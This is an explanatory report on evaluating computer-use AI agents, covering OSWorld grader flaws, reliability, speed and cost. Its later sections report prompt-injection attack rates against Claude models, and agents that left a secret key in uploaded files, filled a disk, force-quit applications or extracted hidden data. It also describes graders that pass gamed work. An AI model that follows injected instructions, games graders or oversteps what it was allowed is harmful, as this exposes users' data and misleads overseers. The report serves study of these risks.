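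Zhu and colleagues estimated that this lowered the Chrome score of ByteDance's UI-TARS by 28 percentage points. But the 13 affected tasks make up 28% of the 46 Chrome tasks, so the estimate holds only if UI-TARS would otherwise have completed all 13. That is unlikely for a model that failed more than half of OSWorld, so 28 points is better treated as an upper limit. On the full benchmark, the 13 tasks are worth at most 3.5 points.

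The repair released that same month, July 2025, fixed part of the problem. XLANG Lab updated the code that reads web pages, and for some tasks it changed the grader to check a page's address, which tends to change less often, instead of its structure. It also labelled the tasks most likely to break again. The lab's account of the repair doesn't mention the 13 tasks, so it is unclear whether all of them were fixed. Epoch AI later found a TripAdvisor hotel-search task whose grader still relied on exact positions in the page's code, so the next redesign could break it.

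### How high can a score go?

If 10% of the tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score 90%, almost exactly Intelligence-Indeed Agent's score in Yutori's table. The actual maximum is less certain, because an agent can pass the median-price task by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer, and some invalid tasks are too easy to pass.

The last ten points on OSWorld-Verified are therefore weak evidence of skill, and a higher score in that range can be a bad sign. An agent that has learned which wrong answers the graders require would score higher than one that answers correctly, but it would be less useful.

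Grading errors could lower the ceiling further on OSWorld 2.0, where a task counts as finished only if the agent satisfies all of its roughly 27 checkpoints. If each checkpoint had an independent 1% chance of rejecting correct work, a perfect agent would finish only

0.99^27 ≈ 76%

of the tasks, although its partial score would be 99%. The 1% is an assumption, and real errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would raise the ceiling. No audit comparable to those by Dong or Cui and colleagues has yet covered OSWorld 2.0.

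### Passes the agent didn't earn

Cui and colleagues also reviewed every run that the graders had passed, about 200 in all, and found no false successes. If 1.5% of passes were false, a sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time. The true rate of false successes for Sonnet 4.5 is therefore probably below 1.5%, assuming the reviewers missed nothing.

Some graders pass work that should fail. In one OSWorld task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the agent has to zoom out a little. Epoch AI found that the grader checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent would pass even if it shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10%. More generally, Zhu and colleagues point out that OSWorld's graders inspect only the parts of the computer relevant to a task, so an agent could complete the task, delete an unrelated folder and still get full marks.

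Graders on other benchmarks have these gaps too. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the graders for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. One AI agent read each grader's code and looked for flaws, and a second tried to refute what the first found. Of the 158 suspected flaws that the second agent could not refute, 91 made a grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. For 27 of the tasks, the researchers confirmed a flaw by running an example. One grader for a medical survival analysis passed a solution whose survival times were random numbers.

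This is consistent with the clean result for Sonnet 4.5, because Zhang and colleagues looked for bad work that a grader would accept, while Cui and colleagues looked at work an agent had done. An agent that is trying to do the task will rarely submit random numbers. The risk is greater if developers use such graders as the reward in training, because the agent then gets thousands of chances to stumble on incorrect work that passes.

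### Do the errors hit all agents alike?

Faulty graders can change the ranking of agents if some agents are more likely than others to produce the results those graders accept. If every agent lost the same number of points to bad graders, the scores would be too low but the ranking would be right.

A grader can fail an agent for the method it used, even when the agent completed the task. Sonnet 4.5 changed Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands, but the grader recognised only changes made through the browser's settings and marked the task as failed. Such a grader favours models trained on recordings of people, who mostly use menus, over agents that tend to use code.

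Other tasks favour agents that write code. These include the roughly 15% that Epoch AI counts as needing only a terminal, such as force-quitting a frozen program from the command line. Agents can sometimes write code even without a code tool. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, in a harness without one, install two Python packages for handling tables and use them to build a contact list. A leaderboard entry labelled "no coding action" can therefore include some work done in code.

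Agents also differ in how readily they give up, which matters on tasks that the benchmark labels impossible. XLANG Lab found that it had given some tasks this label wrongly because it hadn't considered using a second program. The grader would have failed a resourceful agent that completed one of those tasks and passed a weaker one that gave up. In another task, the user wants Bluetooth switched off on a computer where it is already unavailable, so an agent could reasonably report either success or failure.

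These differences could shift scores by several points. If one agent's habits suited the graders on half of the 34 tasks that Cui and colleagues identified, it would score 4.7 points more than an equally capable agent whose habits suited none of them. Uneven grading errors could also make two nearly equal models look further apart. The maintainers measured Fable 5 at 86.0% and Opus 5 at 83.4%. If 10% of Fable 5's failures and 22% of Opus 5's were grading errors, their true rates would be 87.4% and 87.1%. These error rates are hypothetical, because nobody has published an audit of either model's failures.

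### Would a model grade better than a script?

A model grader can accept "Mount Huashan.jpg" even if no one listed it in advance. But a model that reads only screenshots can't detect whether the agent saved a file or changed a hidden setting. Cui and colleagues compared several model graders on Sonnet 4.5's 361 runs, using their human reviewers' decisions as the standard. The counts for the models in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

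| Grader | Evidence used | False failures | False successes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified's scripts | Final state of the computer | 34 | 0 | 91% |
| Model | Last screenshot | 64 | 29 | 74% |
| Model | Last 15 screenshots and all actions | 25 | 30 | 85% |
| Model that can also inspect the computer | Screenshots, files, settings and programs | 11 | 14 | 93% |

The scripts were more accurate than the two model graders that saw only a record of the run. The model grader that could also open programs and run commands was slightly more accurate than the scripts, but it passed 14 runs that should have failed. The comparison slightly favors the scripts, because the researchers kept a script's mark whenever their two reviewers disagreed. All the model graders used Sonnet 4.5, the same model as the agent, so they may have missed the same mistakes the agent did.

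*VeriCUA* (2026) also reports wrong passes on OSWorld tasks, where a model judging from images passed 27.9% of the runs that had failed. A grader that explored the computer before deciding lowered this to 13.9%, partly because it could decline to give a verdict. It gave a verdict in only 78% of cases, and 88.7% of those verdicts were right.

Screenshots still help reviewers check a script's marks. When Dong and colleagues removed them from the recordings, GPT-5.5 detected 8 rejected solutions instead of 14, and the Claude model detected 6 instead of 10.

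The grading method also affects accuracy. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures agreement with people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its own grader scored 0.64 and 0.58 on two sets of recordings, while Online-Mind2Web's automatic judge scored 0.44 and 0.26. Switching the older judge to a newer model, GPT-5.2, improved its agreement only modestly.

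Model graders can also be inconsistent. When Zhang and colleagues gave the judge of MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, the same answers twice, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47. A script normally gives the same mark to the same final state, so its mistakes are repeatable and easier to find.

Benchmark developers often don't measure how reliable their graders are. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. When a single script does all the grading, there is no second grader to compare it with.

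A model can supply that second opinion without replacing the script. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, the model that could inspect the computer passed about 50 of the 159 runs the scripts had failed. Those 50 appear to include nearly all of the 34 false failures. A person who reviewed only those runs would have checked less than a third of the failures and found almost every solution the scripts had wrongly rejected.

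## How repeatable, fast and costly are the successes?

Success rates don't measure repeatability, speed or cost. On short tasks, the best agents of 2026 do well on all three. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 OSWorld tasks, averaging 90 seconds and 53 cents per task. On the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the same model took about 15 minutes and cost more than $6 per task.

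### Once, at least once, or every time

Suppose an agent has a chance p(i) of completing task i in any one attempt. Then, averaging over all tasks,

success rate = average of p(i),

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p(i))^k,

pass^k = average of p(i)^k.

Pass@k is the share of tasks the agent completes at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it completes every time. With a single attempt, both equal the success rate.

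An erratic agent and a steady agent could both score 85%. Suppose the erratic one has an independent 85% chance of success on each attempt at any task. In five attempts, it completes almost every task at least once (1 − 0.15^5 = 99.99%) but only 44% of tasks all five times (0.85^5). If the steady one always completes the same 85% of tasks and never completes the rest, it scores 85% whether the measure is success on one attempt, at least once in five, or all five times. The erratic agent is better for someone who can check each result and try again, while the steady one is better for someone who runs the same job unattended every week, as long as the job is among those it can do.

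Testers don't know p(i), so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. If an agent completes a task in four runs out of five, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Six pairs contain two successes, so the task counts as 60% towards pass^2. Every pair contains at least one success, so it counts as 100% towards pass@2.

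### Agents that succeed once and then fail

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, April 2026) reports that Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), but only about 36% in all ten (pass^10). The agent was therefore far from consistent, though also far from purely erratic. If it had had its average 62.6% chance of success on every task, its pass^10 would have been below 1%.

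The researchers then ran six agents three times each. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the share of each agent's successful runs that were on tasks it completed all three times. This share is also an estimate of how likely an agent that has just completed a task is to complete it again in both of the next two runs.

| Agent | One attempt | All three attempts | Successes on tasks it always completed |
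|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
| GPT-5, with Agent S3's settings | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with Agent S3's settings | 32.9% | 22.2% | 67% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 60% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 55% |

The stronger agents were also more consistent. Sonnet 4.6 may have been more consistent than the table suggests. The study came out before Anthropic found the low token limit in its own harness, and if OSWorld's scripts had a similar limit, it could have cut Claude off in some runs but not others.

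### Why do the results vary?

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed one condition at a time and compared the same tasks before and after. They used McNemar's test to count the tasks that became reliable, meaning that the agent now completed all three runs (b), and those that stopped being reliable (c). The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A net change of 20 tasks is therefore significant if no more than 104 tasks changed status, and a net change of 10 only if no more than 26 did.

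McNemar's test does not count a change from one success in three attempts to two. The researchers therefore added the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the tasks by how much their number of successes changed and checks whether the improvements outweigh the declines. They made 24 comparisons with two tests each, so about two of the 48 results would be significant by chance. The larger effects are too big for this to matter, but the small ones call for some caution.

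**Randomness in the model** explains only part of the variation. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and setting its "temperature" to zero stops this. The researchers did this with three open-weight models, on servers set up so that other requests couldn't affect the output. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Even without this randomness, each model completed some tasks in one run and failed them in another. The remaining differences presumably came from the computer, such as a window opening slightly later.

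Claude's three-run figure fell from 61.2% to 55.7% when the desktop's wallpaper, icons, pointer size, dock position and time zone changed between runs. GPT-5's fell by about four points, which was not significant, and Kimi's hardly changed. The researchers describe the changes as purely cosmetic, although a new time zone could change the date in a task that depends on it.

Unclear instructions had a larger effect. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite each instruction to mention whatever the grader checked, and corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand. With the new instructions, GPT-5's three-run figure rose from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%, while Kimi gained less than three points.

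Some of that gain came from working around faulty tasks. One instruction asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the grader accepted only a document with exactly three entries. Agents failed all three runs with that instruction, then passed all three when it was rewritten to ask for three addresses. Their results were already consistent before the change, so it improved only their success rate on this task. Clearer instructions also made GPT-5 and Claude more consistent, raising the figure in the table's last column to 85% and 92%, respectively. Kimi's stayed at about 70%.

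Agents did best when they could learn what the user meant. When asked to "add a note" to a slide, Kimi added a comment, but the grader was checking for speaker notes. A simulated user explained the mistake and Kimi fixed it. Kimi's three-run figure rose from 35.7% to 63.4% with up to five such retries, but only to 49.6% when the agent was told that it had failed but not why. Real users can give the same kind of help, but only if they're there to notice the mistake.

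**Changes of plan** between runs also contributed. The researchers compared an agent's good and bad runs, wrote a plan from them and gave it to the agent for its next attempts. GPT-5's figure rose from 57.6% to 65.1% after two rounds. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round, then rose to 66.2% after the second. The researchers suspect the plans didn't help Claude because it tends to solve tasks with code, whose effects are hard to see in the screenshots used to write the plans.

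### GPT-6 Astra in five runs

By September, at least one agent was much more consistent. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers who built *cua-speedrun* ran GPT-6 Astra five times at low effort on 50 OSWorld tasks. It completed 42 tasks every time, two four times and six never, giving a success rate of 87.2%, a pass@5 of 88.0% and a pass^5 of 84.0%. Over three runs, about 98% of its successes would be on tasks it completed all three times, compared with 87% for Sonnet 4.6.

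The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because the Carnegie Mellon group had removed every task that needs a live website. Still, Astra's results are very close to those of the imaginary steady agent. Some of the six tasks it never completed may be impossible to pass, since Epoch AI considers about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks invalid. The group repeated only the short tasks, so it is unknown whether Astra is as steady on OSWorld 2.0.

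### Timing an agent

Companies that time their own agents may use different computers, delays between actions and rules for when the clock starts. *cua-speedrun* runs every agent on the same kind of virtual machine in the same cloud service. It times each attempt from when the agent receives the instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit, which excludes preparing the computer and grading the result. It restarts the task if the infrastructure fails, but counts attempts in which the agent fails.

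A full OSWorld run takes a long time, so the group looked for a smaller set that would give similar results. They chose 50 of the 295 offline tasks by matching the pattern of scores from nine agents. When they left one agent out of the selection and predicted its full score from the 50 tasks, they were off by an average of 2.2 points. For OSWorld 2.0, they used 52 tasks. The table shows some of the 77 combinations of model, harness and effort they tested. Scores include partial credit, and all figures are averages per task.

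| Model and effort | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8%, 90 seconds, $0.53 | 68.2%, 15 minutes, $6.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 91.6%, 127 seconds, $0.71 | 76.9%, 21 minutes, $8.18 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6%, 86 seconds, $0.39 | 52.1%, 23 minutes, $10.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6%, 127 seconds, $0.11 | 35.3%, 23 minutes, $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6%, 250 seconds, $0.22 | 59.9%, 34 minutes, $2.91 |
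| Kimi K3, max | 89.6%, 444 seconds, $0.50 | 28.5%, 80 minutes, $5.63 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal | 61.6%, 264 seconds, $0.08 | 34.0%, 25 minutes, $0.39 |

A system is on the frontier of speed and score if no other system is both faster and scores at least as high. On the short tasks, the frontier runs from OpenAI's low-cost GPT-5.6 Luna (61.8% in 74 seconds) through Opus 5 and Astra at low effort to Astra at xhigh. On OSWorld 2.0, every system on the frontier is a version of Astra. No open-weight model is on either frontier. On the short tasks, Kimi K3 scores the same as Astra at high effort but takes 4.4 times as long.

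The order of Opus 5 and Astra at low effort is less certain than the frontier suggests. Their times differ by 3.6 seconds, and Astra's average varied by about two seconds from run to run. Their scores differ by 3.2 points, or less than two tasks out of 50.

Agents spend most of their time exchanging messages with the model. When Astra at xhigh could request only one action per reply, its score stayed at 91.6% but its time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Reasoning too little can also waste time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low effort and 268 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations. Medium effort also raised its score from 33.6% to 57.6%.

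An agent can take longer to finish when its screenshots arrive sooner. OSWorld's software normally waits two seconds after each action before taking a screenshot. When the group built a version that returns one within 28 milliseconds, Astra's average time rose from 90 to 99 seconds. In one case, Astra opened a "Save As" window and received a screenshot from before the window had appeared. It requested a new one 5.8 seconds later.

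### Are agents faster than people?

The students in OSWorld's human baseline took a median of 112 seconds per task. Astra's average of 90 seconds is shorter, and its median is probably shorter still, because a few very long tasks usually pull an average up. As recently as 2025, according to *cua-speedrun*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang found in *OSWorld-Human* that agents took longer than people. But the students worked on all 369 original tasks and didn't know the software, so an experienced user might well finish a two-minute task faster than Astra.

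The gap looks much larger on OSWorld 2.0. A person would need an estimated median of about 1.6 hours to finish a task, while Astra at high effort averaged 15 minutes, roughly a sixth of that. However, Astra's average includes tasks it left unfinished. Its partial score was 75.0%, so the user would still have had work to do.

### OpenAI's simulated minutes

OpenAI also gave times for its two OSWorld 2.0 results. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, 47% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. The times come from what OpenAI calls "latency simulations", so they are modelled rather than directly measured. OpenAI doesn't say what it simulated, such as the model's speed or the computer's delays.

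*cua-speedrun* calculates how long each agent would have taken if every model wrote 100 tokens per second, then adds the computer's recorded time. Opus 5 at low effort was slightly faster than Astra in measured time, but it is slower in this calculation because it writes more tokens per task (1,795 against 1,579). If OpenAI's simulation also assumed a fixed speed, the times it gives depend on that assumption.

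In the Carnegie Mellon test, Astra took only about half of OpenAI's 40-minute figure, even at xhigh effort. The tasks, effort and harness may all have differed, so the ratio between the times of OpenAI's two models is more useful than the minutes, though it also depends on the settings. On the short tasks at xhigh, Astra took 127 seconds and Sol took 108, but Astra scored ten points higher. At low effort, Astra was faster and scored higher than Sol at xhigh.

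### What does a task cost?

Anthropic plotted OSWorld 2.0 scores against cost and concluded in July that Opus 5 outperformed every other model at any given cost. Opus 5 beat Fable 5 for just over a third of the money. Its tokens cost half as much, which explains only part of the saving. If the mix of input and output was similar, it must also have used about 30% fewer tokens.

Anthropic's claim didn't hold in the Carnegie Mellon test, though the group ran Opus 5 on the long tasks only at low effort. Opus 5 scored 52.1% for $10.01 per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort scored 59.9% for $2.91. Astra at low effort also scored higher and cost less than Opus 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, had similarly found in July that, on its general index of ability, Opus 5 at lower effort was slightly behind the GPT-5.6 models at the same cost.

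Astra's bill was lower than Opus 5's even though each of its tokens costs twice as much. Output tokens made up only a small part of each bill. Opus 5 wrote 30,820 per task, which cost $0.77 at $25 per million, and Astra wrote 10,190, which cost $0.51 at $50 per million. Nearly all the rest was for input, because the model rereads the instruction, earlier steps and screenshots on every call. Opus 5 sent 147 batches of actions per task, and Astra sent 43.

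Token prices are therefore a poor guide to the price of a task. Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. Opus 5.5's tokens cost 20% less than Opus 5's, but Anthropic estimates that the model costs 40% less to run on typical work, partly because it uses fewer tokens. Rereading stored input also costs 60% less, which should help an agent that spends most of its budget on reading. If the 40% saving applied to OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5.5 would cost about $6 per task, down from $10 for Opus 5 and close to Astra's cost.

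A fixed budget can change which agent comes first. With no limit, Astra leads on OSWorld 2.0 with 76.9%. At $3 per task, the best of the tested systems is Gemini 3.8 Flash with 59.9%, and at 50 cents it is Muse Spark 1.3 with 34.0%. On the short tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna scores 81.6% with a budget of three cents. These budgets cover the cost of the model but not of the virtual machine.

### Paying for ten attempts

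Agent S3 with GPT-5 costs about $0.72 per rollout, so ten rollouts cost about $7.20 per task, excluding the model calls for the notes and the judge. Running all 361 tasks costs about $2,600 with ten rollouts per task, compared with $260 with one. The extra $2,340 raised the score by 7.3 points, or about 26 tasks, which is roughly $90 per additional task solved. The rollouts can run in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest one and the judge.

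Making ten attempts at each task made some sense with GPT-5 because its results varied so much, but it makes little sense with Astra, whose results are steady. On the short tasks, making five attempts and having a perfect judge pick the best one would have raised Astra's success rate from 87.2% to 88.0% and the cost per task from $0.53 to about $2.66. Repeated attempts may help more on OSWorld 2.0, where Astra has more room to improve, but ten would cost $63 to $82 per task.

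## What do high scores leave out about real work?

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed about 83% of OSWorld-Verified's tasks but only 20.6% of the long workflows in OSWorld 2.0, and no other model in the new benchmark's first results did better. Length alone could explain the drop, because an agent can be good at almost every step and still fail most long jobs. The workflows take a person about 48 times as long as the older tasks. If a workflow were simply 48 short tasks in a row, an agent that got each one right 83% of the time would finish without a mistake only about 0.01% of the time (0.83^48). To finish 20.6% of workflows, it would need to get each short task right 96.8% of the time. Real workflows aren't chains like this, because an agent can go back and repair a mistake.

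The researchers limited each reply to 16,000 tokens, which may also have lowered the 20.6%. Anthropic had found that limit too low on the older benchmark. But Anthropic's own partial score for Opus 4.8 was only 0.9 points higher than the researchers', so the limit probably had little effect, unless Anthropic used the same limit.

### Where long jobs go wrong

*OSWorld 2.0* examines the agents' recorded runs and finds that they rarely failed because of basic clicking or coding. More often, they lost track of the job as a whole.

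In the purchasing task where the budget and supplier change, the agent records approved purchases in a workbook, and new instructions can arrive while it is doing something else. Claude Opus 4.7 preserved the workbook's structure but missed an approval from a colleague. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the purchases.

Agents also guessed or continued when they should have asked. One task is to apply for a DS-2019, a document that exchange visitors to the United States need, with some of the financial evidence missing. The agent can ask a simulated user for the evidence, but the weaker agents submitted the incomplete application.

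In the expense-claim task, the agent submitted the claim without noticing that details were wrong and images were missing, though it had first read some of those details correctly. Agents often keep such facts only in their condensed reasoning, where they can be lost over hundreds of steps. Every model spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from or repairing mistakes.

Other failures came more from how agents see the screen. On a travel site, a pop-up moves continuously, so its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks where the screenshot showed it. A person would close it easily. Among tasks that a skilled person could finish in under 30 minutes, agents did well on only 11% and badly on 44%. This is a small group of tasks, but the results suggest that length isn't the only difficulty.

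Agents still do much worse on longer workflows. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

An agent that scores low on tasks with changing instructions may have gone wrong before the first change arrived, so the researchers checked whether each agent had reached the difficulty, and whether it had then handled it or failed because of it. Agents were weakest at working out facts missing from the instructions, tracking many items, resolving conflicts between records and keeping up with changes. The evidence on some of these is limited, because only ten tasks change during the run and only six require the agent to ask the user something. Opus 4.7 averaged 52.0 on those six and GPT-5.5 averaged 43.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

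### Which of these problems have later models reduced?

On 1 September, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 finished 41.7% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, some of them modified. Two days later, Snorkel AI published a write-up of a talk about *OSWorld 2.0*. Its headline, that agents still fail four out of five tasks, matched the older results from June. Later models clearly make fewer of these mistakes in total, but it's harder to say which kinds have become less common, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't break down their scores by type of failure.

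Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 provides some indirect evidence. Anthropic had other Claude models put Opus 5 through about 3,200 simulated sessions, some on a Linux desktop, and judge its behaviour. Opus 5 left out fewer important facts than Opus 4.8 and was more open about its own bad or lazy work, so a user is more likely to learn that a job is incomplete. But it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8. Many of those constraints limited what the model was allowed to do, so the result is weaker evidence about whether it would forget a required filename.

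Anthropic's staff noticed that Opus 5 sometimes kept rechecking answers it had already verified, while outside pilot users found that it sometimes investigated too little or didn't follow an instruction completely. Neither group gave a rate for these problems. Anthropic's results don't show whether Opus 5 is better at noticing a message that arrives halfway through a task.

### When people bring their own tasks

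In OSWorld, researchers chose the tasks and a program decides whether the agent passed. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users do both. A user picks Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop with files or websites, and writes an instruction. Two unnamed agents attempt it on identical virtual machines. The user then watches both recordings, judges whether each agent succeeded, and says which was better.

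The researchers collected 3,418 votes, about half of them from paid participants, and kept 2,201 after removing duplicates, unsuitable requests and agents that performed very poorly. They converted the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two agents have ratings E(A) and E(B), the chance that a user prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((E(B) − E(A)) / 400)).

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with a score of 1167, and OpenAI's Operator scored 1064, so users would prefer Sonnet 4 to Operator about 64% of the time. Users judged that Sonnet 4 had completed 52.0% of its tasks.

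CoAct-1, the framework with a coordinator, a programmer and a screen operator, had scored 60.8% on OSWorld, far above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's roughly 36%. But on users' own tasks, CoAct-1 completed 41.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 52.3%. Wang and colleagues found that agents with extra tools often picked the wrong tool or used it badly. However, CoAct-1 received only 110 votes, so the 10.5-point gap is barely larger than chance could produce.

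Wang and colleagues also sorted 1,000 of the users' tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first on both kinds, but ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's than on the others, as one would expect if its training had prepared it for that kind of task in particular.

Users' preferences depended mainly on whether the agent completed the task. They also liked agents that planned sensibly, recovered from errors and asked questions when necessary, even if the agent didn't finish. Operator completed a smaller share of its tasks than CoAct-1 (37.4%) but was rated slightly higher. OSWorld gives no credit for sensible planning, error recovery or asking questions, although these matter a good deal to someone who has to take over a half-finished job.

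Users aren't perfect judges either. Someone watching a recording may not notice that a number in a spreadsheet is wrong or that the agent never saved a file. When three people independently labelled 100 recordings, their agreement on whether the agent had succeeded was 0.78 after correcting for chance, which is fairly good. The larger limitation is that the newest agents in the study date from 2025, so the results are better evidence about how benchmarks can mislead than about what current models can do.

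### One receipt after another

A lot of office work involves repeating the same small job many times. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks of this kind, such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report or marking a class's exam papers. Most take between 50 and 200 steps. The agent might be told only to file a report from the receipts on the desktop, so it has to work out the procedure, repeat it for every receipt and then complete the summary.

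Small error rates add up quickly in such work. An agent that enters each receipt correctly 98% of the time would get all 30 receipts right only about 55% of the time (0.98^30). One wrong amount also makes the total wrong, and an entry in the wrong row can push later entries out of place.

The table compares GPT-5.4, the strongest agent tested, with five people who hadn't helped build the tasks. The two figures in each cell are apparently scores on an easier set and a harder one.

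| Type of work | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 82.9% / 61.2% | 93.3% / 82.8% |
| Academic credentials | 67.7% / 56.0% | 87.6% / 75.8% |
| Education | 57.8% / 35.4% | 84.4% / 76.8% |
| Note taking | 79.0% / 65.7% | 94.1% / 88.3% |
| Insurance | 54.1% / 38.6% | 86.5% / 74.2% |

People made mistakes too. GPT-5.4 scored only about ten points below them on the easier business tasks, but more than 40 points below them on the harder education tasks.

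The gaps between agents also grew on OS-Marathon, which a buyer who looked only at OSWorld-Verified would have missed. GPT-5.4 led UiPath's framework with Claude Opus 4.5 by about eight points on OSWorld-Verified (75.0% to 67.1%) and by about 36 points on the easier OS-Marathon tasks (68.3% to 31.9%).

In the January version of *OS-Marathon*, which had a different set of tasks, agents often made up values for form fields and didn't plan the full series of repetitions. Wu and colleagues found that giving each receipt to a separate agent made things worse, because one agent's mistake misled the next. StateAct, Salesforce's framework, did gain from splitting up long jobs on OSWorld 2.0, perhaps because its main agent can read the saved files and correct them. Showing the agent one human demonstration of the repeated part helped on OS-Marathon, and would be practical in an office where someone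 already knows the procedure.

### Hostile text on the screen

A success rate measures how many tasks an agent completes but not the harm it does along the way. One source of harm is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or email, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. An agent that can read private files and send messages could then leak those files.

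Anthropic tests this with Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures, from the security company Gray Swan. In the computer-use test, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. The table combines results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 and its later one for Opus 5, all with extended reasoning on. The safeguards are detectors that look for injected instructions.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | With safeguards | Scenarios breached at least once | With safeguards |
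|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 6.2% | 6 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.1% | 5.1% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on OSWorld, which tests desktop tasks, but it was far easier to hijack, so anyone choosing between them by that score alone would have picked the less secure model.

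Anthropic acknowledged the decline but wrote that its safeguards closed the gap in practice. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, doubts this and calls the safeguards a patch applied at deployment. The computer-use results support the critique. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded about eight times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7. Anthropic's claim holds up much better for web browsing, where safeguards cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% in a separate test with 129 scenarios.

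Agents seem particularly vulnerable to attack when they work through a screen. In February, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

In the computer-use test, attackers succeeded about a thirteenth as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. In the browser test, they succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when Opus 5 had no safeguards and in none when it had Anthropic's strongest set, which also blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described the browser result as a possible solution, but noted that OpenAI had said the problem may never be fully solved.

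Zero breaches in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the true rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2%. With one breach in 14, it could be as high as about a third. Professional testers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, so attackers who worked directly on Opus 5 might find others. But Shade's 200 attempts at a known scenario are more than most real attackers would get. Real attackers usually don't know how the agent is set up, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be detected.

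Rival models may be more vulnerable to attack. In another Gray Swan test, which covers coding and other tools as well as computer use, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan built the test with government institutes and several AI developers. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra.

### Doing more than the user asked

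An agent can also cause harm without any attacker. *OSWorld 2.0* includes checks for side effects in some of its tasks. One agent uploaded a project to GitLab as instructed but left a secret access key in the files. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and ended up with a full disk. A third repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

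Across 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from an application in about 14%. Whether this counts as misbehaviour depends on what the user has allowed. StateAct works directly on files and databases by design, and it scored higher for doing so. The same shortcut is a problem if the interface would have required confirmation or hidden another person's data.

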